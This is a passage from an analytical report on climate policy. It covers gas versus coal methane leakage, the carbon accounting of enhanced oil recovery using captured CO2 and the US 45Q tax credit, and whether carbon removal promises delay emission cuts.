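| Life-cycle emissions, Gordon (2023) | 100 years | 7.6 percent |
| Life-cycle emissions, Gordon | 20 years | 4.7 percent |
| Gas-fired electricity, Environmental Defense Fund, in Scientific American | Near term | 2.7 percent |
| Including sulphur dioxide but no methane from coal mines, quoted in CleanTechnica's *What Is An Acceptable Methane Leakage Rate?* (2023) | 20 years | 0.2 percent |

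The lowest figure is a poor guide to policy because it credits coal for a pollutant that damages people's health and assumes that coal mines leak no methane. The industry's objection to the higher thresholds is more reasonable. The American Gas Association's *Evaluating net life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions intensities from gas and coal* points out that these thresholds leave out how efficiently gas plants turn fuel into electricity. Including this would raise the threshold for power generation.

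Actual leakage is uncertain. In an older estimate reported in Scientific American's *Leaky Methane Makes Natural Gas Bad for Global Warming*, the researcher Stefan Schwietzke used atmospheric methane measurements to put average global leakage at 2 to 4 percent. *Reality Check*, from RMI (formerly the Rocky Mountain Institute), reports that more recent aerial surveys and satellites have found larger and more frequent leaks than expected. The Permian Basin, a large American oil and gas region, has especially high rates. The gas association says inventories and recent studies put leakage far below 4.7 percent.

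If average leakage is 2 to 4 percent, gas is better than coal over a century, but whether it is better over 20 years depends on which threshold is right. These thresholds compare one unit of gas power with one unit of coal power. If cheap gas also increases electricity use or replaces some clean power, a lower leakage rate is enough to cancel the boom's overall benefit.

### Gas as a bridge

Supporters of gas see it as a bridge fuel that reduces emissions while clean power is still too expensive or scarce. Their best evidence is how fast American coal use fell. Between 2005 and 2019, coal's share of electricity fell from 50 to 23 percent. Gas rose from 19 to 38 percent and renewables from 9 to 18 percent, so gas replaced about twice as much of coal's share as renewables did. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) attributes 30 percent of the fall in power-sector emissions over this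 period to renewables and a larger share to the switch from coal to gas.

Greenpeace gave gas less credit. Its analysis, reported in World Pipelines' *Renewables biggest factor in slashing US emissions*, found that renewables and efficiency together made up for 56 percent of the decline in coal between 2007 and 2013. Much of the difference arises because Greenpeace counted saved energy as a replacement for coal. Neither calculation shows how much coal power would have closed without cheap gas.

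Regional data are a more direct problem for the model, in which cheap gas reduces coal and clean output by the same percentage. Trembath, Swain and Shellenberger, of the Breakthrough Institute, found that gas overwhelmingly replaced coal between 2007 and 2013, while nuclear and hydroelectric output remained stable or rose in regions where gas grew. Clean output may have held up because clean plants are cheap to run once built, in which case gas could still have discouraged companies from building new ones. Acemoglu and colleagues also tried a version in which gas replaces coal more easily than clean power, and got similar results, but the two elasticities they used differed only slightly (2 and 1.86).

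Supporters can also point to the falling cost of clean power. By 2017 new solar and onshore wind plants were competitive with fossil fuel, as Popp and colleagues report, and batteries had become much cheaper too. These figures show no clear sign of a lasting setback to research, but they don't rule one out, because costs can keep falling for years thanks to inventions made before 2010, and large-scale manufacturing lowers them as well. Research accounted for about 60 percent of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012, according to a study that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, so fewer inventions could still slow later progress. Batteries are weaker evidence for either side, because much of the research on them was for phones and cars, which do not compete with gas power.

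The short-run benefit of gas is therefore better established than the fossil-fuel trap. There is good evidence that cheap gas reduced clean patenting, but much less evidence that the loss was permanent or slowed the fall in costs. The rise in European gas prices in 2021 and 2022 offers a test. If cheap gas was holding back clean research, firms that sell mainly in Europe should have increased their clean patenting more than firms that sell mainly in North America. A quick recovery in clean patenting would support the link between prices and research but count against the idea that cheap gas diverted research permanently.

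Researchers could also follow the inventors who stopped filing clean patents after 2009 to see whether they moved to fossil fuel, batteries or other industries. The hardest question is whether the missing patents mattered. Researchers could help answer it by comparing solar and wind manufacturers that were more and less exposed to cheap American gas, while accounting for subsidies and scale of production. If cheap gas diverted effort from clean innovation for long, the more exposed firms should have produced fewer important inventions and cut costs more slowly.

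## Carbon capture that produces more oil

Carbon capture removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power plant or factory, so the plant can keep burning fossil fuel while emitting less. It is expensive, and the owner earns nothing from the captured gas unless someone pays for it. In the United States the main customers are oil companies, which inject the gas into old oilfields to push out more oil, a process called enhanced oil recovery (EOR). Part of the gas stays underground, but burning the extra oil causes emissions. Like shale gas, EOR with captured carbon dioxide is therefore grey in the wider sense.

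### From the power plant to the oilfield

Most capture plants pass the exhaust through a liquid that absorbs carbon dioxide. Heating the liquid releases the gas, and compressors make it dense enough to travel by pipeline. All of this takes energy. Almutairi and Pierru's *Mitigating Climate Change While Producing More Oil* gives the example of a gas-fired plant that turns 51.5 percent of its fuel energy into electricity without capture and 45.7 percent with it. With capture, the plant burns about 13 percent more fuel for the same output. Some of the carbon dioxide it captures comes from that extra fuel, and a tenth of its carbon dioxide still escapes, so each ton that goes underground lowers emissions by only about 0.87 tons, including a small loss for pipeline transport.

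Injecting carbon dioxide is usually the last stage of producing oil from a field. Oil first flows under the reservoir's own pressure, and the operator later injects water to push out more. When water injection stops working well, the operator injects carbon dioxide at high pressure. The gas mixes with the remaining oil, which swells, thins and flows more easily to the production wells. Much of the gas comes up with the oil, and the operator separates it, compresses it and injects it again.

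*Environmental and Operational Performance of CO2-EOR as a CCUS Technology* (Núñez-López, Gil-Egui and Hosseini, 2019) explains that as much as half of the injected gas stays in the rock. Some dissolves in the reservoir's fluids, and some gets trapped in small pores or under layers of rock. Operators see this as a loss, because they have to buy new gas to replace it. If they keep reinjecting the gas that comes back up, the amount they buy is roughly the amount they store.

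The purchased gas helps the climate only if it would otherwise have entered the air. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Can CO2-EOR really provide carbon-negative oil?* (2019) that more than 70 percent of the carbon dioxide injected in American fields came from natural underground deposits. Companies mine this gas, which would otherwise have stayed underground, because few capture plants are close to oilfields.

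### The carbon account for one ton

For captured gas, Almutairi and Pierru derive a formula for the effect on world emissions. Per ton stored, it amounts to

net saving = r − b × (m − d × m′)

Here r is the 0.87 tons of emissions avoided at the power plant, and b is the number of extra barrels of oil that each stored ton produces. Each of those barrels causes m tons of emissions, including those from energy used at the oilfield. The extra oil lowers the world price, which displaces some oil from other producers. The displacement share, d, is the number of barrels displaced by each extra barrel, and m′ is the emissions from a displaced barrel. If both kinds of oil are equally polluting, the formula becomes r − b × m × (1 − d), so only the extra oil that doesn't displace other oil reduces the project's climate benefit.

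With conventional methods, storing a ton of CO2 produces about 3.33 barrels of oil. Almutairi and Pierru put emissions at 0.54 tons per barrel for this oil and 0.58 tons for the oil it displaces, which is mostly heavy crude. The 3.33 barrels therefore cause 1.80 tons of emissions, about twice what the capture plant avoided. The project reduces total emissions only if each extra barrel displaces at least 0.48 barrels of other oil. If both kinds of oil caused 0.54 tons per barrel, it would have to displace at least 0.51 barrels.

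An operator can also use more carbon dioxide per barrel. The table applies the formula to the three methods Almutairi and Pierru consider. Negative numbers mean total emissions rise.

| Method | Barrels per ton stored | Net saving, no displacement | Net saving, about half displaced | Net saving, 84 percent displaced | Break-even displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 3.33 | −0.92 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 48 percent |
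| More gas per barrel | 1.67 | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 3 percent |
| Maximum storage | 1.11 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.82 | none needed |

The IEA reports that American operators inject 300 to 600 kilograms of carbon dioxide per barrel, which falls between the first two rows. Displacement matters a great deal at 300 kilograms and much less at 600.

The displacement share depends on how strongly producers and consumers respond to the lower oil price. If s is the elasticity of supply and n the elasticity of demand, ignoring its minus sign,

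d = s/(s + n)

Most of the extra oil replaces other producers' output if those producers respond to price more strongly than consumers do. Otherwise, consumers burn most of it as additional oil. Almutairi and Pierru use short-run elasticities from research on the oil market, 0.056 for supply and 0.055 for demand, which imply that just over half of the extra oil displaces other production. Both responses probably grow over time, but the share stays near half if they grow by similar amounts.

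### Why published estimates disagree

The best-known favourable estimate comes from the IEA's 2015 report, *Storing CO2 through Enhanced Oil Recovery*. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supports carbon capture, explains the calculation in *Net CO₂ Emission Reductions from Anthropogenic CO₂-EOR* (2019). Each ton of CO₂ stored yields about 3.33 barrels of oil. Each of these barrels causes 0.54 tons of emissions, compared with 0.51 tons for a conventional barrel. 84 percent of the new oil displaces conventional oil. The net saving is 0.63 tons per ton stored, more than 12 times the 0.05 tons that Almutairi and Pierru calculate for the same method.

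Almost all of the gap comes from the share of the extra oil that is assumed to displace other oil. Changing only that share in the IEA's calculation, from 84 percent to just over half, reduces the saving from 0.63 to 0.06 tons. Almutairi and Pierru also subtract the energy used for capture, which the IEA left out, but they assume that the displaced oil is dirtier, and these two changes nearly cancel. For the IEA's 84 percent to be right, supply would have to be about five times as responsive to price as demand. The IEA's share came from a large simulation of the oil market. The lower share is based on measured elasticities that anyone can check, which is a reason to prefer it, although Almutairi and Pierru acknowledge that nobody knows the elasticities precisely.

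The saving also depends on which type of oil is displaced. CATF reports that, with displacement still at 84 percent, the saving falls to 0.47 tons if the new oil replaces the cleanest crude and rises to 1.50 tons if it replaces the dirtiest.

Many life-cycle studies give no credit for displaced oil, so their results are much less favourable. According to Núñez-López and colleagues, Jaramillo and colleagues (2009) found that an operator would need to store 0.62 tons of carbon dioxide per barrel to offset all emissions. A large Texan field in their study stored about 0.2 tons. Azzolina and colleagues (2016) put emissions at 0.685 tons per barrel before subtracting the stored gas and a credit for electricity from the power plant that supplies the carbon dioxide. The credit assumes that this electricity replaces power from the American grid. Studies therefore differ in where they draw the system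 boundary as well as in how they treat the oil market.

Results also depend on how many years a study covers. Núñez-López and colleagues simulated 25 years of injection at the Cranfield oilfield in Mississippi. They counted emissions from the oilfield onwards but not from capture, and assumed no displacement. At first the field stored more carbon dioxide than its operation and oil emitted, because most of the injected gas was newly purchased. Later, more of the gas was recycled, so the operator bought less while still producing oil. With the two best injection methods, total emissions overtook total storage after 13 to 18 years. Injecting surplus gas into a saltwater formation beneath the oil delayed or prevented this.

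Gasós, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon footprint of oil produced through enhanced oil recovery using carbon dioxide*, examined whether 16 actual projects could produce carbon-neutral oil with carbon dioxide captured from the air. Over the injection period alone, 5 of the 16 stored more carbon dioxide than they emitted, but none did when the researchers included the oil produced earlier from the same field. This is because burning a ton of oil creates about three tons of carbon dioxide, which at reservoir pressure takes up at least three times as much space as the oil did. Some projects can look carbon-neutral during the injection period only because the operator had already replaced much of the oil with water, which the gas can then push out.

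The oil an old field has already produced is irrelevant to a decision about its future, because those emissions have already happened. The right comparison for a new field covers its full lifetime, since the company can still choose not to develop it. Gasós and colleagues draw the same distinction. But they count every barrel as additional, so their results show whether the oil is carbon-neutral, not whether a project raises world emissions.

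The IEA warns of another error, counting the same stored ton twice. If a coal plant pays an oil company to store its carbon dioxide, they cannot claim both low-carbon electricity and low-carbon oil for that ton.

An oilfield that already uses mined carbon dioxide can avoid most of these problems by switching to captured gas, because it produces the same amount of oil as before. Almutairi and Pierru point out that such a switch doesn't affect the oil market, so it saves the full 0.87 tons. This assumes that the gas the field no longer needs from the deposit stays there and does not go to another oilfield.

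### The 45Q tax credit

The United States subsidises carbon capture through the Section 45Q tax credit, which Congress created in 2008 and enlarged in 2018 and 2022. The 2022 law offered up to $85 for each ton of captured gas stored without producing oil, but only up to $60 for a ton used in oil recovery. A budget law signed on 4 July 2025 raised the oil-recovery credit to $85 as well. Clifford Chance's *Enhanced Oil Recovery and Carbon Capture* (2025), a law firm's briefing, explains that the higher rate applies only to capture equipment placed in service after that date. Owners must also meet wage and apprenticeship rules to receive the full amount. For gas captured directly from the air, the oil-recovery credit rose from $130 to $180 a ton.

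The credit depends on how much carbon dioxide is captured and stored, not on the net effect on emissions. If each barrel from conventional oil recovery displaces about half a barrel of other oil, the credit of $85 per ton stored comes to about $1,700 per ton of emissions avoided. If each barrel displaces 84 percent of a barrel, it comes to about $120. Storage without oil production costs the government about $97 per ton avoided, not counting the energy used for injection.

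The old rates implied that a ton used for oil recovery was worth about 71 percent as much to the climate as one stored without oil. Almutairi and Pierru's figures imply 6 percent for conventional recovery and up to 69 percent for maximum storage. The old credit was already a little generous to oil recovery, which now earns as much per ton as storage without oil despite the difference in emissions.

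In *Increasing subsidies for anthropogenic carbon capture*, Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy that serves the energy industry, argued for equal credits on the grounds that oil recovery often leads to lower net emissions than storage alone. This is possible but requires high displacement. With the emissions per barrel that Almutairi and Pierru use, oil recovery has lower net emissions than storage alone only if each new barrel displaces more than 0.93 barrels of other oil. Less displacement is enough if the displaced oil is much dirtier.

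#### Effect on oil projects

Enverus, another industry consultancy, estimated that the change lowers the oil price at which a conventional recovery project breaks even from $28 to $16 a barrel. The best remaining shale sites in the Permian Basin break even at $27, according to World Oil's *OBBA 45Q tax credit shift cuts E&P costs by 40%, says Enverus* (2025). These costs are modelled rather than taken from completed projects, but the size of the change is plausible. An extra $25 per ton lowers costs by about $12 a barrel if each barrel takes about half a ton of carbon dioxide, which is within the American range. This calculation also assumes that the oil producer receives the whole benefit, though the owner of the capture plant may keep part of it.

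Oil recovery is also easier to start. Storing carbon dioxide without producing oil requires an EPA Class VI well permit, which can take years to get. Oil recovery can use Class II wells, which have less demanding permits and monitoring, and the pipelines are often already in place.

The higher credit could still reduce the net emissions from each barrel. Operators used to inject as little carbon dioxide as they could because they had to pay for it. Now the credit is worth about $26 per barrel when a ton of carbon dioxide produces 3.33 barrels, and about $51 when it produces 1.67. If enough of that money reaches the operator, using more carbon dioxide per barrel becomes worthwhile. Moving from 3.33 to 1.67 barrels per ton raises the net saving from 0.05 to 0.46 tons per ton stored, even if each barrel displaces only about half a barrel of other oil.

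#### The cost to taxpayers

In *Surging Subsidies for Enhanced Oil Recovery* (2026), Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, calls for ending the 45Q tax credit for oil recovery. The US Treasury expects 45Q to cost $67.9 billion between 2026 and 2035, up from $43.4 billion in its previous ten-year estimate. Earth Track attributes most of the increase to the higher rate for oil recovery. It also says that more than 90 percent of the carbon dioxide captured in the United States in 2025 went to oil recovery, and that most of the subsidy goes to fossil-fuel industries rather than those that are hardest to clean up, such as steel and cement.

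Earth Track's points about the cost and the use of the gas are strong, although the $67.9 billion covers every kind of storage and use. Its claim that oil recovery has no climate benefit is less well supported. The claim relies partly on a 2025 review by Jabbar and colleagues, which found that oil recovered with industrial carbon dioxide had emissions 4 to 11 percent above those of average crude. That comparison is per barrel, so it doesn't show what happens to total emissions when captured gas replaces mined gas, or when the gas would otherwise have gone into the air.

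#### Checking what stays underground

To claim the storage credit, owners must show how much gas they have stored securely underground. The tax rules rely on an EPA reporting programme called subpart RR. An operator in the programme must have an approved monitoring plan and report each year how much gas it received, injected and stored. For oil recovery, an independent engineer or geologist can also certify the amount in some circumstances.

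In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending subpart RR for all years after 2024. The Treasury responded that December with a temporary alternative, described in the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Treasury Establishes 45Q Carbon Capture Tax Credit Safe Harbor for Verifying CO2 Sequestration*. If the EPA did not open its reporting system for 2025 by 10 June 2026, owners could have an independent engineer or geologist certify the same information under penalty of perjury. They would keep the certificate in their own records rather than file it with their tax return. The notice did not define "independent", so it is unclear whether an engineer who earns much of his income from the owner would qualify.

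Weaker reporting makes it easier to claim credits for gas that has leaked, for instance through abandoned wells. The IEA's 2015 analysis assumed that 99 percent of the gas delivered to an oilfield stays there, and a 5,000-year simulation of the Weyburn field suggests that the field is well suited to long-term storage. If these estimates hold elsewhere, leakage affects the carbon account far less than displacement does. But even perfect monitoring of the stored gas would miss emissions from the oil, which neither the EPA's reports nor the engineer's certificate measures.

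### Oil revenue as a way to pay for capture

Supporters of the credit argue that oil sales pay for capture plants and pipelines that would otherwise be too expensive, and that building them makes later ones cheaper. The IEA considered this potentially more important than the carbon the projects themselves save. In its 2019 scenario for meeting climate goals, capture grows from about 30 million tons a year to nearly 2,400 million by 2040. In *Extended 45Q Tax Credit in Trump’s One Big Beautiful Bill*, eight professors at Imperial College London accept the argument, even though they say that burning the oil emits more than standard projects store. They see oil recovery as a transitional step that needs strict accounting and continued investment in permanent storage.

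Pipelines are the best evidence for this view. Most carbon dioxide pipelines in the United States serve oil recovery, and some could later carry the gas to other storage sites. Oil revenue also makes projects more durable. The EIA projected in *Tax credits drive carbon capture deployment in our Annual Energy Outlook* (2025) that storage without oil recovery would start to decline after 2041 as credits expired, while oil recovery would stay fairly steady. But the same revenue also sustains oil production.

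The evidence on capture plants is weaker. American companies have used carbon dioxide for oil recovery since the early 1970s, but they have relied mainly on carbon dioxide mined from natural deposits. The captured carbon dioxide they use comes mostly from ethanol plants, natural gas processing and hydrogen production. Ethanol plants and gas processing produce a fairly pure stream that is cheap to capture. So decades of oil revenue have paid for little capture at power plants, steelworks or cement works, where capture is harder. Supporters can reply that the earlier subsidies were too small to change this.

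As of 2026, captured carbon dioxide remains a small part of the American energy system. The EIA estimated that 12 million tons went to oil recovery in 2024 and almost none was stored without producing oil. Under the old credit rates, it expected storage without oil to reach 52 million tons in 2040, about twice the 26 million it projected for oil recovery in 2044. Earth Track reports that in the EIA's 2026 outlook, capture at coal and gas power plants grows only from the early 2030s. EIA analysts told Earth Track that their model still can't fully represent new oil-recovery projects, and that better modelling would probably show oil recovery continuing to outcompete storage without oil in many places.

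The effect of the 2025 change therefore depends largely on where the gas would have gone without it. With conventional recovery and displacement of about half, storing a ton in an oilfield saves 0.05 tons if the gas would otherwise have entered the air. A ton that would have gone into a saltwater formation would have saved 0.87 tons there, so sending it to an oilfield loses 0.82. The higher credit would need to bring in about 16 newly captured tons to make up for each diverted ton, or slightly less than one if operators used twice as much gas per barrel. Records of new capture plants, storage projects that switch to oil, and gas injected per barrel would show which case is closer to the truth.

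## Whether the promise of carbon capture delays emission cuts

Governments or companies may put off emission cuts because they expect a capture plant to be built, so the plant can affect emissions years before it stores any carbon dioxide. *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020), from the British environmental think tank Green Alliance, gives an example. For years, officials approved new coal plants on condition that they were "capture ready", meaning that their owners could add capture equipment later. Until the owners add it, these plants pollute like any other coal plant.

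When the promise of carbon capture delays emission cuts, researchers call it mitigation deterrence. In *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018) define the term to include delays caused by merely considering a remedy. Most of the research is about carbon removal and solar geoengineering rather than capture at power plants. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, for instance by planting trees, or by burning crops in power plants that store the carbon dioxide. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Carbon removal is an especially tempting reason to delay cuts because it promises to undo past emissions.

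Markusson and his co-authors consider deterrence harmful when decision-makers overrate carbon removal, but not in itself. Choosing removal would be sensible if it did everything an emission cut does and cost less. Even removal that works can be a poor substitute, because removing carbon dioxide later doesn't make the air healthier to breathe, as burning less coal does.

### How large the effect could be

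In 2020 Duncan McLaren estimated how much extra carbon could enter the atmosphere by 2100 in a world aiming for 1.5°C of warming. He distinguished three forms of deterrence.

In the first form, a government plans removal in place of cuts and the removal fails. Suppose a country that would have cut 100 million tons decides to cut 60 and remove 40. If it removes only 10, net emissions will be 30 million tons higher than under the original plan. The second form covers side effects, such as clearing land to grow fuel crops or selling captured carbon dioxide for oil recovery. In the third, people forgo cuts without planning matching removal. McLaren imagines volunteers planting trees that should absorb 100 tons. The volunteers, the landowner and a buyer of carbon credits might each take this as permission to emit 100 tons, although the trees can offset only 100 tons in total.

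| Form of deterrence | What McLaren counted | Billion tons of carbon by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned removal replaces cuts and fails | 70 percent of the 71 to 327 billion tons of removal in climate scenarios | 50–229 |
| Side effects | 25–79 from oil recovery and 0–55 from land use | 25–134 |
| Cuts forgone | All remaining cuts that cost over $100 per ton of carbon dioxide | 182–297 |
| Total | | 371–545 |

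The 70 percent is a central figure from studies comparing scenarios with more and less removal. For the third form, McLaren started from a future with little climate policy, in which avoiding about 543 billion tons of carbon would cost more than $100 per ton of carbon dioxide. He chose that price because advocates often promise removal for less. He then subtracted the emissions that the 1.5°C limit still allows and the removal already planned, and counted the rest as at risk.

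Scenarios that plan more removal leave fewer cuts to forgo, so the high total combines 229 with 182 and the low total combines 50 with 297. This is why the totals are not the sums of the low and high figures above them. Either total equals decades of emissions at the late-2010s rate. McLaren calculated that emissions on this scale would add 0.6 to 0.9°C of warming if the climate responds as expected, and up to 1.4°C if it is unusually sensitive.

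This is a worst case, and McLaren presents it as one. He assumed that none of the planned removal works and that people give up every expensive cut, and he left out ways in which removal might encourage cuts. The calculation uses no data on actual decisions by governments or firms. In the high case, the first and third forms add 411 billion tons. If half of the removal worked and people gave up only a quarter of the expensive cuts, these two forms would add about 160 billion tons. The oil figure also counts every extra barrel as an addition to total oil use. If half of that oil displaced other oil, the upper estimate for oil recovery would fall to about zero.

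The estimate therefore shows that deterrence could be large enough to matter, but it cannot show how much is happening.

### Why climate scenarios postpone cuts

Much of the planned removal comes from integrated assessment models, which combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy. Researchers set a temperature goal for the end of the century, and the model looks for the cheapest way to meet it. Future costs count for less than present ones. At a discount rate r, a removal that costs R dollars in t years counts today as

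R/(1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, removing a ton in 50 years for $500 costs about $44 in present terms, so the model's plan includes the removal instead of a cut that costs $100 now. At 2 percent, the removal costs about $186 in present terms, and the plan includes the cut instead. The choice can depend on the discount rate even when everyone agrees about the technology.

The swap also requires the model to treat a ton removed later as equivalent to a ton avoided now. This is possible when only the temperature in 2100 matters, because the modeled temperature can exceed the limit for a few decades and then return to it. McLaren recommends ruling out such an overshoot. Models then couldn't use late removal to make up for delayed cuts, though they might need some removal sooner.

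Grant (2021) describes this substitution in a climate-economy model as a form of mitigation deterrence. In *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) review the wider debate and find that researchers commonly recognise deterrence in modelled scenarios. They trace much of the disagreement about the risk to how researchers define deterrence. For example, someone who looks for a change in public opinion may not find deterrence, even though it is easy to find in scenarios.

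Governments don't have to follow a cost-minimising scenario, but scenarios influence which targets look achievable. Markusson and his co-authors argue that large amounts of modelled carbon removal have helped sustain the view that the world can meet its climate targets without disruptive change.

#### Forecast and built capacity

Carbon capture capacity has repeatedly fallen short of plans. In 2009 the IEA published a roadmap with 100 large projects by 2020, storing about 300 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Actual capacity was about 40 million tons a year in 2020 and a little over 50 million in early 2025. The roadmap described what climate goals required, not what the IEA thought most likely, but anyone who delayed emission cuts because they expected that capacity would have been far off. Capacity also fell short of the path to the 2040 level in the IEA's 2019 scenario, since growing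 towards that level at a steady rate would have required roughly 100 million tons a year by 2025.

McLaren's removal figures, taken from the main set of 1.5°C scenarios, average about 3 to 13 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year between 2020 and 2100. Even the lower figure is more than 60 times the capture capacity of 2025, most of which captures carbon dioxide from industry rather than from the air. According to *Life in the hole* (2022), a later paper from Markusson's group, nobody had yet used any technique at large scale to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Trees store carbon reliably enough in small projects, but nobody has planted them for removal on the scale the scenarios assume.

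### Telling the public about a remedy

Many experiments have tested whether learning about carbon removal or solar geoengineering makes people less willing to support emission cuts. Researchers usually give one group a short text about the technology, give another group no text about it, and compare the groups' answers.

A 2017 experiment by Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, with 984 American adults, found that reading about certain kinds of carbon removal made climate change seem less threatening, which in turn lowered support for emission cuts. Later work by some of the same researchers found very small effects or none, depending on the study design, according to the University of Michigan Ford School's summary, *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*.

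Other studies suggest the opposite. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, found that Americans who read about geoengineering were more likely to support a carbon tax. In a German experiment with about 650 people, those who learned about geoengineering bought more carbon offsets. One explanation is that people take climate change more seriously when they hear that scientists are considering something so drastic.

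*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the main analyses in both studies adjusted for answers people gave after reading the text, which can undo the benefit of random assignment. Antoan's team avoided this and registered its analysis in advance. Among 2,509 Americans, information about solar geoengineering had no clear effect on support for eight climate policies. Among those who also read about cutting emissions, support rose by an estimated 0.05 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Geoengineering information did make people less confident that technology could solve the problem without emission cuts, by 0.14 standard deviations. Another experiment, with 2,284 Americans, measured donations and petition clicks as well as opinions, and also found no significant effect.

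Differences in wording may explain some of the conflict between studies. In an experiment by Raimi and colleagues, a highly optimistic description of solar geoengineering lowered support for emission cuts, while a more moderate one did not. Antoan and colleagues tested a balanced description that mentioned risks, but companies promoting a technology have little reason to be so careful. The null results are therefore good evidence about the effects of neutral information but weaker evidence about the effects of advertising.

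#### A test on Facebook

Merk and Wagner ran the largest experiments, reported in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*. They showed advertisements for a large American environmental group to about 340,000 Facebook users. In the first experiment, with about 172,000 users, advertisements about solar geoengineering attracted about as many "likes" as similar ones about clean technology. The main exceptions were with a hostile version that called geoengineering an excuse by oil companies.

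In the second experiment, researchers invited about 91,000 people interested in the environment to sign up for a newsletter. The table shows the percentage who signed up.

| Message | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 2.06 | 1.34 | 0.75 |
| Removal, with a warning not to be distracted from cuts | 1.32 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Removal, as a way to avoid cuts | 1.17 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
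| Solar geoengineering, with the same warning | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Solar geoengineering, as a way to avoid cuts | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Sign-ups fell by more than a third among liberals, whichever remedy the message mentioned, and also fell among moderates. The differences among conservatives were not significant. Merk and Wagner interpret the decline as a loss of engagement with climate action, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "little effect" in their title.

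The decline may not have been deterrence, though. Sign-ups also fell when the message insisted on cutting emissions, and the messages that promoted a remedy asked people to support work on it instead of work on cuts. People may have found an unfamiliar technology less appealing. A third experiment, which used the same messages to attract likes from about 82,000 users, had mixed results. Among moderates, the solar geoengineering message with the warning attracted more likes than the message about cuts (3.56 percent against 2.55 percent).

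Together, the experiments give little reason to expect that balanced information about a remedy will greatly reduce public support for emission cuts. But they measure reactions to a few sentences, mostly among Americans, so they provide little evidence about what happens after years of promises.

### Effects on governments and firms

Surveys of the public don't show whether governments or companies are delaying emission cuts. A government can delay cuts even if its voters still want them, because delay saves money and protects existing industries. A company can also delay them if it owns a coal plant that would lose its value under strict climate policy.

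Emissions trading is one way that carbon removal can delay emission cuts. Suppose a government caps emissions at 100 million tons but lets firms emit another 10 million if they buy credits for removing the same amount. If the removal works, net emissions are still 100 million, and they fall only if the government also lowers the cap. If the removal fails, net emissions are 110 million. Removal credits can also lower the carbon price, which weakens the incentive to cut emissions for every firm in the market.

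There is little evidence on actual decisions. The capture-ready coal plants fit the theory well, but officials might have approved some of them anyway. A useful study would compare similar plants in places where capture-readiness helped an application and places where it didn't, and record how many owners later installed the equipment. An earlier survey that Merk and Wagner cite found deterrence among laypeople but not among geoengineering experts. This is mildly reassuring about the people who advise governments, but they don't set carbon caps or own power plants.

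Fear that a technology will discourage emission cuts can also affect policy. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) ran a game in which one player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others, the citizens, decided how much to contribute to cuts. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. Policymakers expected citizens to stop, so they rejected geoengineering even though using it would have left everyone better off. The players were not real officials and faced no industry lobbying, so the game tests a mistaken belief about voters rather than the pressures that might lead a government to delay cuts.

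### The case for developing the remedy anyway

Some emissions, particularly from farming and aviation, are very hard to avoid. Markusson and McLaren themselves, in American University's *When essential research might be a bad thing* (2019), see little or no hope of avoiding harmful climate change without a lot of carbon removal. Sloot and Bostrom (2024), in *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*, warn that rejecting removal for fear that it will deter emission cuts could itself make climate targets unreachable. McLaren accepts that removal is needed but adds that people can label more emissions unavoidable once it is available. For example, a steelmaker might call its emissions unavoidable to keep an old furnace running when a cleaner process exists.

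Waiting can also be rational if the remedy is likely enough to work. Suppose a cut costs $100 a ton today. A ton that stays in the air causes $150 of damage, and one that somebody removes in 50 years causes $50 of damage before then. The removal costs $20, with all amounts in today's money. If q is the probability that the removal happens,

expected cost of waiting = 70q + 150(1 − q)

Waiting is cheaper than cutting only if q, the probability that removal works, is above 62.5 percent. In a model that assumes removal will certainly work, waiting costs $70 and is the better choice. If the probability is 50 percent, the expected cost of waiting is $110, and cutting now is better. But a company that pays for neither the damage nor the removal saves $100 by waiting, whatever the probability. So the argument that delay can be rational applies to a planner who counts all the costs, and few of the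 people making these decisions are in that position.

Research can also lower unwarranted confidence in a remedy. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of ocean iron fertilisation, which adds iron to seawater so that algae absorb more carbon dioxide. Critics feared that field tests would encourage people to rely on it. Instead, more than a dozen tests raised doubts about whether it worked, and governments and funders turned to other methods. This is a point in favour of testing early, but it is only one case, and successful tests could have had the opposite effect.

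#### Separate targets

Countries, cities and companies now commonly promise "net zero", which means they will remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they still emit. The promise doesn't specify how much they will cut emissions. A country that emits 100 million tons a year could reach net zero by cutting 90 million and removing 10 million, or by cutting 50 million and removing 50 million. If the removal fails, the first plan still adds 10 million tons to the air each year, and the second adds 50 million.

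McLaren and colleagues proposed in 2019 that governments set separate targets for emission cuts and carbon removal, so that they cannot use progress on one to excuse failure on the other. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, also favour separate mandates. They argue that, depending on policy design, removal can either prolong fossil fuel use or, if accompanied by rapid cuts, bring net zero closer. Mandating some removal soon would also show earlier whether it works, while there is still time to cut emissions further if it doesn't.

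If removal becomes cheap and reliable, a country with a separate, fixed target for emission cuts will still pay for some cuts that removal could have replaced. Separate targets work best against the first form of deterrence, in which removal formally replaces cuts. They are less effective against the third, because a government that expects cheap removal later can set itself an easier target for cuts.

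## Grid batteries that shift coal power

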